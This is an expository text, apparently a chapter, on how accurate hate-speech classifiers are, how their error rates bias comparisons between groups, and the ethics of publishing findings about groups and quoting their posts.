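Most test datasets contain a much higher proportion of hate than real platforms do. *HateDay* avoids this by sampling 240,000 tweets at random from everything people posted on 21 September 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. An average of 0.7% were hateful, with the share ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

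The team measured classifiers by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds for flagging a post. To calculate it, one ranks the posts from the highest hate score to the lowest, works out the precision each time the list reaches a hateful post, and takes the mean. Suppose three of ten posts are hateful, and a classifier ranks them first, fourth and tenth:

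Average precision = (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3 = 0.6, or 60%

Across models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's constructed test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on *HateDay*'s random tweets.

Some of this drop would occur even if the classifiers made errors at the same rates everywhere, because precision falls when hate is rarer. For the classifier in the earlier 1,000-post example, which flags 80% of hateful posts and about 6% of harmless ones, precision would change like this:

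| Share of posts that are hateful | Share of flagged posts that are hateful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.7% | 8% |

The low figure is the relevant one for a platform, since it describes what would happen to the posts that the classifier flags.

Hateful tweets were rare, and classifiers also confused them with other tweets. Among the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores in each sample, about a third were offensive but did not attack anyone for belonging to a group. Some neutral tweets that reported hate also scored high, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Hate about politics or gender was especially common among the tweets that classifiers missed.

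The best classifier for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain these scores by itself. English has the most labelled data, yet its best classifier reached only 10.1%, slightly below the best for Indonesian. Across the 12 samples, performance had no significant link with the amount of labelled data. Classifiers did better where academic datasets covered the same targets as real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. Political hate, for example, is common in English tweets but neglected in the datasets. Differences in how common hate is may also affect the scores. Some samples contain so few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya) that their results are imprecise.

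The team concluded that public classifiers make too many errors to remove posts without human review. To catch more than 80% of hate, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. At 0.7% prevalence, they would find roughly one hateful tweet for every 18 they read. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would catch 20–40% of the hate in most languages. The team tested models available in August 2024, and platforms can do better with private models, user reports and each account's history. But any platform that relies on human review has to pay people to read many posts, including the worst on the site.

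### An audit of five commercial services

Websites without their own classifier can send posts to a company that returns a score. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues made more than five million queries to such services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Two of their four datasets show the pattern well. HateXplain contains short posts by real people, often with open insults. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that imply hate without slurs.

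| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI is probably a misprint, because OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen implies a rate of about 54%. Even so, every service over-moderated more on HateXplain and under-moderated more on ToxiGen. A stricter threshold would catch more of the implied hate but also remove more harmless posts.

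To test how words for minorities affected the services' scores, the team replaced them with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most words for minorities raised the hate score. "Gay" had one of the largest effects, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino and Asian people had little effect or lowered the score, and some services missed more of the hate against these groups. The team thinks the training data contained too few hateful posts about them.

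In another experiment, the team masked words in misclassified sentences to estimate how much each contributed to the error. Group names such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless sentences towards the hateful label, while words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed hateful sentences towards the harmless one.

Google's service did worst on sentences about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400 in ToxiGen, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences, and it classified at most 215 of the 400 correctly, barely better than chance. Google's documentation warns customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", but this does not help someone whose post a customer has already deleted.

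The researchers also read 928 wrongly flagged texts. Counter-speech accounted for 6–9% of each service's errors, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These shares don't measure how often a service flags either kind of text. Sabadin and colleagues measured those rates for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small language model built for moderation, which flagged about 65% of the counter-speech in their tests and 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

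### What Twitch's filter blocks

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back unwanted chat messages. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025 by having bots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets on streams that only the researchers could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments, but only 6–7% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate.

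The team then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced the group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110, which suggests that it relies heavily on slurs and little on the meaning of the rest of the message.

Twitch's AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words. Researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one, although Twitch's rules allow such words when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked phrases likely to trigger the filter, so these rates do not apply to ordinary chat. Across the study's four datasets, AutoMod blocked about 16% of harmless comments.

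AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the bots posted them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. Small changes in spelling could also defeat it. On one set of sensitive phrases, some changes cut the share it caught from 100% to 4%, although it still caught most disguised versions of the n-word. A harasser can therefore get many insults past the filter by misspelling them, while a teacher who spells the same words correctly is likely to have the message blocked.

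### Disagreement between systems

One site may remove a post that another leaves up, because the sites use different classifiers. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They generated 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with stock phrases, most of them hateful. Each system scored every sentence from 0 to 1. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

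Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave them 0.42. These averages may not be comparable, because a score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing in both systems. Comparing one system's scores for different groups is fairer. OpenAI's service averaged 0.81 for sentences that used the same hateful phrases about Christians, almost twice its average for "woke people". Whether this difference is a mistake depends on the platform's rules, because many platforms protect religion but not political opinion.

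The general-purpose language models also gave a yes-or-no answer, and the score at which "no" became "yes" depended on the group. Mistral Large labeled sentences hateful starting at a score of about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asian people. A platform that checked only the scores would miss this difference.

Classifiers sometimes disagree about sentences that have no obvious right label. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. For anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to almost 1, and those from OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Such a sentence could be a taunt or a friendly remark between members of the group, and neither system had the context to distinguish them. Fasching and Lelkes also count high scores for praise of Ku Klux Klan members as false positives. Mistral's service scored this praise above 0.99, and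 OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Many readers would agree with Mistral's score, since praise for the Klan can be hateful even when the wording is polite.

### What tests from 2026 found

Perspective is being retired, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. Newer models are clearly better at recognising implicit hate in some languages, but not everyone has benefited.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in 11 languages. For the harmless cases they used texts that resemble hate, such as counter-speech, and for the hateful cases they used statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. These are the results for two moderation models released in 2025, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard:

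| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard missed more than three-quarters of the hate speech in Hindi, but it also flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language tested. A report that covered only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers look like the group it served best.

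The team also used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. It reached only 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger models. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, which shows that people could judge the texts.

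These rates would be lower for ordinary harmless posts, which look less like hate. The moderation models were also designed to check requests to chatbots, not social-media posts. The study includes authors from a company that builds safety systems. None of this explains why the same model did so much worse in Arabic than in Spanish.

Classifiers trained mostly on explicit hate can fail badly on implicit hate. *ParsHate* (2026), which presents a Persian benchmark, reports that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 both had an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6 respectively on implicit hate, which made up 7% of the hateful posts. Implicit hate made up 22% of the posts GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for Llama 3, but GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hate.

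Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini label 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, so over-moderation was the more common error. Its F1 for detecting hate was 96 for texts about Christians, 75 for texts about Asian people and 76 for texts about Black people. Some of the gap may arise because F1 tends to be higher when more of a group's texts are hateful.

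Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers to identify. For *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that members of the targeted communities had judged. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. For posts containing the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the community's majority no more often than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs studied.

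Adding definitions to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's average hate score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer friendly posts but was also more likely to miss abuse.

Two features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The majority label is also an unreliable standard, because the posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, where people judging the n-word agreed barely more often than they would by chance. WildGuard still clearly failed, because it made no distinction at all.

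Evidence about dialect is less direct. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that nine of ten language models associated African American English with negative adjectives when the speaker was a possible neighbour, and all ten did so for a possible roommate. The study did not test hate detection. But a model with these associations may well rate posts in the dialect more harshly, and platforms should test for this before they deploy a model.

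Chance and Chang used models from 2024. The newest general-purpose models in the other hate-speech tests were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, especially on implicit hate, but they will probably still often misclassify reclaimed slurs when nothing in the post shows who wrote it.

### Why equal error rates can still cause unequal harm

Many audits compare error rates between groups, and a platform might try to make those rates equal. That would remove some unfairness, but the groups could still suffer very different amounts of harm.

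A classifier that misses the same share of hate against two groups can still expose one group to more of it, because the groups may receive different amounts. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 members on a platform. One receives 1,000 hateful posts a month and the other receives 50, and the classifier misses 20% of the hate against each. Members of the first group see up to 200 missed posts a month, and members of the second see up to 10. The classifier's miss rate for the first group would have to fall to 1% to bring its number down to 10 as well.

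The same error can also harm one person more than another. A joke's author loses little if a classifier deletes it, but if it deletes the Mill Street tenant's testimony, other tenants lose a warning about the landlord, and the tenant may not report the next incident. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or leave a platform. Missed hate can be more dangerous during a conflict. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread them further.

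Audits also usually sort posts by the group they mention, because datasets rarely record who wrote them. A classifier would look fair in such an audit if it flagged the same share of harmless posts about Black people and about white people, even if it flagged Black authors more often because of their dialect.

A platform can equalise error rates across languages by raising the lower rate to match the higher one. If a classifier misses 10% of hate in English and 60% in Arabic, the platform could miss 60% in both, which would protect English speakers less without helping Arabic speakers. Lowering the threshold for Arabic would catch more hate, but it would also remove more harmless posts if the classifier cannot tell the two apart. Appeals can restore some of those posts, but only for people who notice the removal and have time to contest it.

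Comparing error rates across groups is still useful, because a large gap is good evidence that something is wrong and harm is much harder to count. A platform would learn more by reporting false positives and false negatives for each language and group, and the number of people affected. It could also ask the targeted groups which mistakes hurt them most. Some people may prefer to see more hate if that means they can speak freely about it, and others may want the opposite.

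## Turning classifier results into claims about groups

Researchers also run classifiers over large collections of posts to measure how common hate is, whom it targets and who writes it. A false positive on a platform means one author loses a post, but in a study thousands of false positives are counted in a percentage that a newspaper may report as a fact about a whole group.

### Hate aimed at a group and hate written by its members

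A headline such as "Northerners linked to 40% of online hate" could mean that northerners receive the hate or that they write it. These claims need different evidence. Annotators can usually tell from a post's text which group it attacks. To find out what northerners write, a researcher has to know which authors are northerners, and few hate-speech datasets record that. Searching for the word "northerners" finds posts about northerners, many written by people who dislike them.

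In 2016 the British think tank Demos studied abuse aimed at women by tracking two sexual insults on Twitter for three weeks. It found 200,000 aggressive tweets sent to 80,000 people, and half of the senders were women, Fortune (2016) reported. Newsweek then ran a headline saying that half of the misogyny on Twitter came from women. Marcotte (2016), in *People love tweeting "slut"*, objected that a search for two words cannot stand for all misogyny. Newsweek also equated half of the senders with half of the misogyny, which is correct only if the women and the men sent the same number of these tweets on average. Public Twitter profiles don't state a person's gender, so even the figure for senders was presumably an estimate.

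Readers can also easily mistake the share of a group's posts that are hateful for the share of its members who write such posts. In the privacy experiment described earlier, three of the ten Twitter authors wrote at least 90% of the hateful tweets. If a few accounts write most of a group's hateful posts, a high share of hateful posts is weak evidence about the group's other members.

### Correcting the number of flagged posts

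Take 100,000 posts of which 0.7% are hateful, the average that *HateDay* found on an ordinary day. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag:

700 hateful posts × 80% = 560

99,300 harmless posts × 2% = 1,986

The classifier flags 2,546 posts, so the apparent rate of hate is 2.5%, more than three times the true rate. Only 22% of the flagged posts are hateful.

A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. The flagged posts are the hateful ones that the classifier catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

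Flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

Prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, (2.546% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 0.7%, the true figure. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The correction can make a large difference. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the model labelled 23.9% of the posts as promotional, but the corrected figure was 15.0%. For educational posts, the correction lowered the share from 23.3% to 19.5%. But the corrected share was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the standard and 24.0% with the other's. The formula corrects the model's departures from the human labels, but it does not establish which annotator was right. This limit also applies to hate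 speech, where annotators often disagree.

### Comparing two groups

A second hypothetical group, B, has the same number of posts and the same prevalence of hate as the first, A. The classifier's false positive rate is 4% for B and 2% for A, perhaps because it is less accurate on the dialect that B's members write in.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 700 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 560 | 560 |
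| Harmless posts flagged | 1,986 | 3,972 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Corrected with the group's own error rates | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Groups A and B post the same amount of hate, but the classifier's raw results make B appear to post 1.8 times as much as A. If a researcher corrects both figures with A's error rates, the apparent ratio rises to 4.6, because the correction removes nearly all of A's false positives but only about half of B's. The corrected figures also look more trustworthy than the raw ones, since the researcher has visibly adjusted for the classifier's mistakes.

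Equal error rates cause the opposite problem by making a real gap look smaller in the raw flagged shares. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of computer-designed drugs, shows that if a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, the apparent difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). The ratio can shrink much further than the difference. If B's true prevalence were 1.4%, twice A's, and the false positive rate were 2% for both, the classifier would flag 3.1% of B's posts and 2.5% of A's, so hate would appear only 1.2 times as common in B's posts.

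The groups' posts also need to be comparable before anyone counts them. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimated how many comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube the public would consider toxic. It compared comments on the same news stories, since one site might otherwise look worse only because controversial stories drew more comments there. People labelled about 1,150 comments from each site, all from August 2021, and the researchers used these labels to interpret a classifier's scores for comments from 2022. This works only if the relationship between scores and labels stays much the same from year to year, so a study covering many years needs new labels along the way.

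### How precise a corrected figure is

Researchers estimate a classifier's error rates from a sample of labelled posts, and when hate is rare, a small mistake in the false positive rate can greatly change the estimated prevalence. Suppose a team checks 1,000 harmless posts from group A and the classifier flags 20 of them. The true false positive rate could plausibly be about 1% to 3%, so the corrected prevalence of hate could be between zero and about 2%. If the team checks 20,000 harmless posts instead, the plausible range for prevalence narrows to about 0.4–1%. To compare the groups, the team would need a similar number from group B. Many published comparisons of groups probably rest on far fewer labels.

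Posts by the same author tend to resemble each other, so a sample of posts is less informative than its size suggests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when it used a model to judge whether pairs of peer review comments were alike. It calculated a range for the corrected figure by randomly redrawing whole papers, with all their comments, 10,000 times and varying the model's error rates each time. A study of hate could redraw authors, with all their posts, in the same way. An estimate that changes greatly when one author is removed describes that author more than the group.

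The formula also fails completely if a classifier flags nothing, because no correction can then recover the prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point in a study of language models that check the work of AI agents carrying out transactions. It also warns against measuring recall on one kind of unit and applying it to another. Using recall from constructed test sentences to correct a count of ordinary tweets would be a similar mistake, because classifiers do much better on test sentences. A weak classifier can also leave a corrected range too wide to be of much use, as *Beyond survivorship bias* notes.

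### What ArabDiscrim can show about Fridays

Zaghouani and colleagues selected ArabDiscrim's posts with a word list and did not use a classifier to find the hateful ones. They nevertheless suggest that the timestamps capture "post prayer hate surges". They report that posts peak on Fridays at 1.8 times an undefined baseline and connect this with discussion after prayers.

The paper's limitations section undermines this claim, because it states that the corpus also contains news reports and anti-racism advocacy. Suppose an ordinary day brings 1,000 matching posts, of which 200 are hateful, and Friday brings 1,800. If the extra 800 are news reports and sermons about equality, Friday has no more hateful posts than other days, and their share of the matching posts falls from 20% to 11%. Religious pages could easily produce such a peak, since a sermon against racism matches the word list as well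 as a racist rant does.

The Friday peak may have nothing to do with discrimination. Friday is part of the weekend in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where most of the pages with a known location are run, and pages may post more about everything that day. ArabDiscrim can't rule this out, because it doesn't include the same pages' posts on other subjects. The posting times don't help explain the peak either. Posts are most frequent at 20:00 GMT, which is 22:00 or later in Cairo, while the main Friday prayer takes place around midday, but that figure covers the whole week and the paper gives no separate hours for Fridays.

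The matches support the narrower claim that posts using these words were more frequent on Fridays than at whatever times the baseline covers. To test for a surge in hate, the team could label a random sample of posts from each day, with the dates hidden from the annotators, and compare the number of hateful posts with the total published by the same pages. This care is worthwhile because "post prayer hate surges" is a claim about what Muslims do after worship, and the corpus does not record the posters' religion.

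Some of the paper's other findings have the same problem. It reports that news pages receive 3.2 times as many shares as community pages and takes this as a sign of "institutional amplification of racism". But shares of a news story about a court ruling against a racist landlord would count too. The paper also concludes that people are often targeted over language, the most frequent ground for discrimination on its list, with 17,131 mentions. But someone can mention the word "language" without targeting anyone.

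Word lists also miss a lot. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested a filter made of the ten words that best predicted toxicity in about 1.7 million comments. The filter found only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless, although its overall accuracy was nearly 95%. ArabDiscrim's list is much longer, but it consists mainly of words for talking about discrimination, so it would probably be a worse guide to the amount of hate.

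### What researchers measured with Perspective

For a decade, many researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to study online discussion in 50 of these papers, compared it with their own classifiers in 83, evaluated language models with it in 61, filtered training data with it in 29 and criticised it in 18.

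Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Not every rude post is hate speech, and hate speech can be politely worded. Some papers used toxicity scores to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues give examples but do not count how many of the 241 papers did this. On tweets by members of the US Congress, toxicity scores agreed poorly with human judgements of incivility, with an F1 of at most 33 out of 100.

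Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of similar posts are toxic. Researchers chose their own cut-offs for calling a post toxic and often did not report them.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving researchers a version number to cite. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models, about 10,000 texts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 were newly counted as toxic. The number of texts counted as toxic fell by 49%, and rescoring also changed a ranking of 37 language models. A researcher who scored one group's posts before the model was retrained and another group's posts afterward could have found a large difference between the groups that came entirely from the retraining.

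Bias in Perspective has already put some comparisons between countries in doubt. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of German text. The paper lists studies that relied on Perspective for German, including one of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which concluded that German and Portuguese messages were more toxic than English ones. The German messages may have been more toxic, but Perspective's scores can't establish that unless someone checks its errors in each language.

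Such checks will soon be harder. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that the company will not help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody can run new posts through Perspective to measure its errors. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, without the texts themselves, so some older results can still be checked. Anyone who has compared groups using posts outside those datasets and still has access should score a labelled sample from each group before the service closes.

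Perspective may have been no worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published more about its model than most companies do, so its failures are unusually easy to document. Researchers who switch to a company's language model may face the same difficulties with less information. They can avoid some of these difficulties by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

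### Guessing an author's race or gender

Researchers sometimes use a classifier to predict an author's race or gender from the text. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, did this to look for bias in three hate-speech datasets. They excluded tweets for which their gender classifier had low confidence, but about one in five of the remaining predictions was still wrong. They used dialect as a proxy for race, counting a tweet as African American English if a classifier rated that as more likely than standard English. They warn that not all African Americans use the dialect and that some of its users are not African American.

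The results differ so much between datasets that they could support opposite headlines. In the Founta dataset, 17.6% of the tweets in African American English had the label "hateful", compared with 4.9% of those in standard English. In HateXplain the figures were 15.3% and 35.0%, and in Davidson they were 4.0% and 7.5%. The three teams collected and labelled their posts differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. None of these figures measures how much hate Black people post. Maronikolakis and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of bias in the data. This is a more reasonable use of guessed demographics, because it tests the labels and makes no claim about the people who wrote the posts.

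If a classifier's errors are unrelated to hate, they tend to make a real gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 1% of men's posts and 0.5% of women's are hateful. With a gender classifier as accurate as this one, about 0.9% of the posts assigned to men would be hateful, and about 0.6% of those assigned to women.

Wrong guesses can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose men and women each write 1,000 posts, and ten posts from each group are hateful. If the gender classifier has learned to associate insults with men, it might attribute 16 of the 20 hateful posts to men and four to women. Men would then appear to write four times as many hateful posts as women. Reporting only the classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal this error, because hateful posts are too rare to affect that figure much.

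Using a classifier to guess people's race or gender creates sensitive information that they never disclosed. Maronikolakis and colleagues caution that others could use such classifiers against people who already face hateful attacks. Researchers who want to know what different groups post can instead ask volunteers to state their own race or gender and share their posts. Volunteers may not be typical of their group, but they know what the study will record about them.

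### How a finding can harm people it does not name

Anonymisation breaks the link between a post and its author, but a landlord can still apply a finding such as "northerners post more hate" to any northerner who asks to see a flat, including those who have never used social media. Some philosophers use the term "group privacy" for the interest that members of a group share in what others can infer about them from their membership. An individual can't protect this interest by opting out of the dataset, because the other members' posts would still support the finding.

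Experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* described group harm in medicine similarly. They thought it resulted from findings that reflect badly on a population, even if nobody learns which individuals took part, and they were especially concerned about findings that reinforce existing stereotypes. *Points of contention* describes a New Zealand case in which a genetic study was reported as showing that Māori carry a gene linked to violence. One ethics committee cited this "warrior gene" as an example of how research can stigmatise a community. Several medical researchers replied that avoiding stigma can leave people worse off. One argued that if a disease is more common among Māori, doctors need to know so that they can offer screening.

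The medical researchers' argument applies well to studies of hate aimed at a group, because the group's members can use the findings to demand protection. It is weaker for studies of hate written by members of a group, because those studies rarely benefit that group, although they may help the people attacked. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* recommends that researchers who study a vulnerable population ask whether the knowledge is likely to benefit that population, and if not, redesign the study or drop the question. Applied strictly, this would let a vulnerable group escape scrutiny for its attacks on another. The paper's advice to plan the presentation of results before the study begins is easier to accept.

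In *When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025), 1,576 people read summaries of research on whether violent video games make players more aggressive. People who rarely played such games changed their beliefs to match whatever the summary reported. Frequent players didn't, and the most frequent players responded to evidence of harm by believing more strongly that the games reduce aggression. If this also holds for other groups, outsiders would believe even false findings about a group, while true findings would fail to persuade the members who might act on them. However, the experiments measured beliefs about games and did not test whether anyone treated players worse.

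Ethics review rarely covers this kind of harm. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups. But under federal rules, ethics boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings, and the committee expected most boards to leave group harm out of their decisions for this reason. So even when a board reviews a study of public posts, which many boards consider exempt, it may never ask how the headline result could harm people outside the dataset.

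### Whether journals should refuse such findings

In August 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* announced in an editorial that it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Under *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, from the journal's publisher, Springer Nature, authors who sort people by race, sex, religion or similar categories should define the categories, explain how they assigned people to them, and explain whether they took account of other factors such as income. Editors may also reject or retract content that undermines a group's rights and dignity, or that "could reasonably be perceived to" do so.

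The psychologist Steven Pinker responded that the journal had become "an enforcer of a political creed", as City Journal reported. The journal defended its decision, as The College Fix reported in *Publication emphasizes guidelines are not mandatory*. *Nature Human Behavior is back, this time touting “allyship”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), a blog post by a critic of the journal, reports that the chief editor partly retreated from the position at a conference in January 2025.

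Fine (2022), in *New 'ethics guidance' for top science journals*, accepts that research can harm groups and that their rights may sometimes outweigh academic freedom, but she does not think editors should veto findings because they expect social harm. Her example is Edward Clarke, a 19th-century Harvard professor who claimed that higher education damages women's fertility. If he had been right, women would have wanted to know. The problem was his bad science, and Fine argues that editors should look for that kind of bias instead, for instance by seeking reviewers with different perspectives.

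In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue that judging research by its possible harm can suppress accurate findings and distort the published record. Suppose five sound studies find that one group posts more hate than another and five find no difference, but journals publish only those that find no difference. Readers would get a false picture of the evidence, and once they learned how journals choose, they would have reason to doubt every study that finds no difference. This would hurt a falsely accused group, because readers would be less likely to believe a study that cleared it.

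Clark and colleagues concede that censorship may sometimes do more good than harm, and they want journals to measure the harm instead of guessing at it. People seem to guess badly. In two studies with 1,865 American adults, reported in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, participants consistently overestimated how harmfully others would react to controversial findings and underestimated the helpful reactions, even when rewarded for accuracy. But an overestimated harm can still be real, and editors may guess better than these members of the public did.

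Editors can often avoid the hardest version of this dispute when a study relies on a classifier. The claim that group B posts 4.6 times as much hate as group A should be rejected because it is false, and a reviewer who asks for the classifier's error rates on group B's posts will discover that without predicting any social harm. Springer Nature's requirements to define categories and consider other factors would help reviewers find such mistakes. The power to refuse whatever might seem to undermine a group's dignity is much harder to defend, since editors could also use it to block a well-measured and useful finding.

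### What a report should state

A study that compares groups should give readers enough information to check whether the difference could come from the method:

- **Sampling.** The authors should state where the posts came from, which search terms and dates they used, and how many people or pages wrote them. They should explain how they decided who belongs to each group, and whether the result concerns hate aimed at the group or written by its members.
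- **Errors in each group.** They should report recall and the false positive rate separately for each group, along with the number of labelled posts behind each figure, who labelled them, and the classifier's version and cut-off score.
- **Uncertainty.** They should give a range for each corrected figure and for the difference between the groups. The range should allow for errors in the estimated recall and false positive rate, and for posts by the same author being alike.
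- **Rival explanations.** They should test whether news coverage, counter-speech, dialect, a change in the classifier or a few prolific accounts could explain the result. If they can't test one of these, they should name it next to the finding.

For the two invented groups, an accurate summary might read: "The classifier flagged 4.5% of group B's posts and 2.5% of group A's. It wrongly flags harmless posts from group B twice as often as those from group A. After correction, we estimate that 0.7% of posts in each group are hateful. The plausible range is about 0.4–1% for group A and similar for group B. We found no evidence that the groups differ, but we could have missed a small difference." A newspaper is less likely to print this than "Group B posts nearly twice as much hate", so researchers should put it in the abstract and the press release, because journalists often read nothing else.

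## Quoting and showing hateful posts in publications

Papers about discrimination usually include example posts because readers can't judge a claim such as "0.7% of posts are hateful" without seeing what the researchers counted as hateful. But quoting a post can undo the anonymisation of the dataset. Even if a team masks every name and shares the data only with approved applicants, any reader of the paper can paste a post quoted word for word into a search engine and may find its author.

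### How often a quotation leads to its author

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that analysed tweets. Of these, 81 (72%) quoted at least one tweet, and for 68 of those 81 (84%), the team traced at least one quoted tweet to its author. The 84% is a share of papers, so the share of individual quotations they could trace may be lower. Only one paper reported consent to disclose identifying information.

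In *Reporting and discoverability of “Tweets” quoted in published scholarship*, Mason and Singh (2022) examined 2,667 tweets quoted in 136 education papers. They could identify who wrote about half of the tweets, and almost every paper quoted at least one tweet whose writer they could identify.

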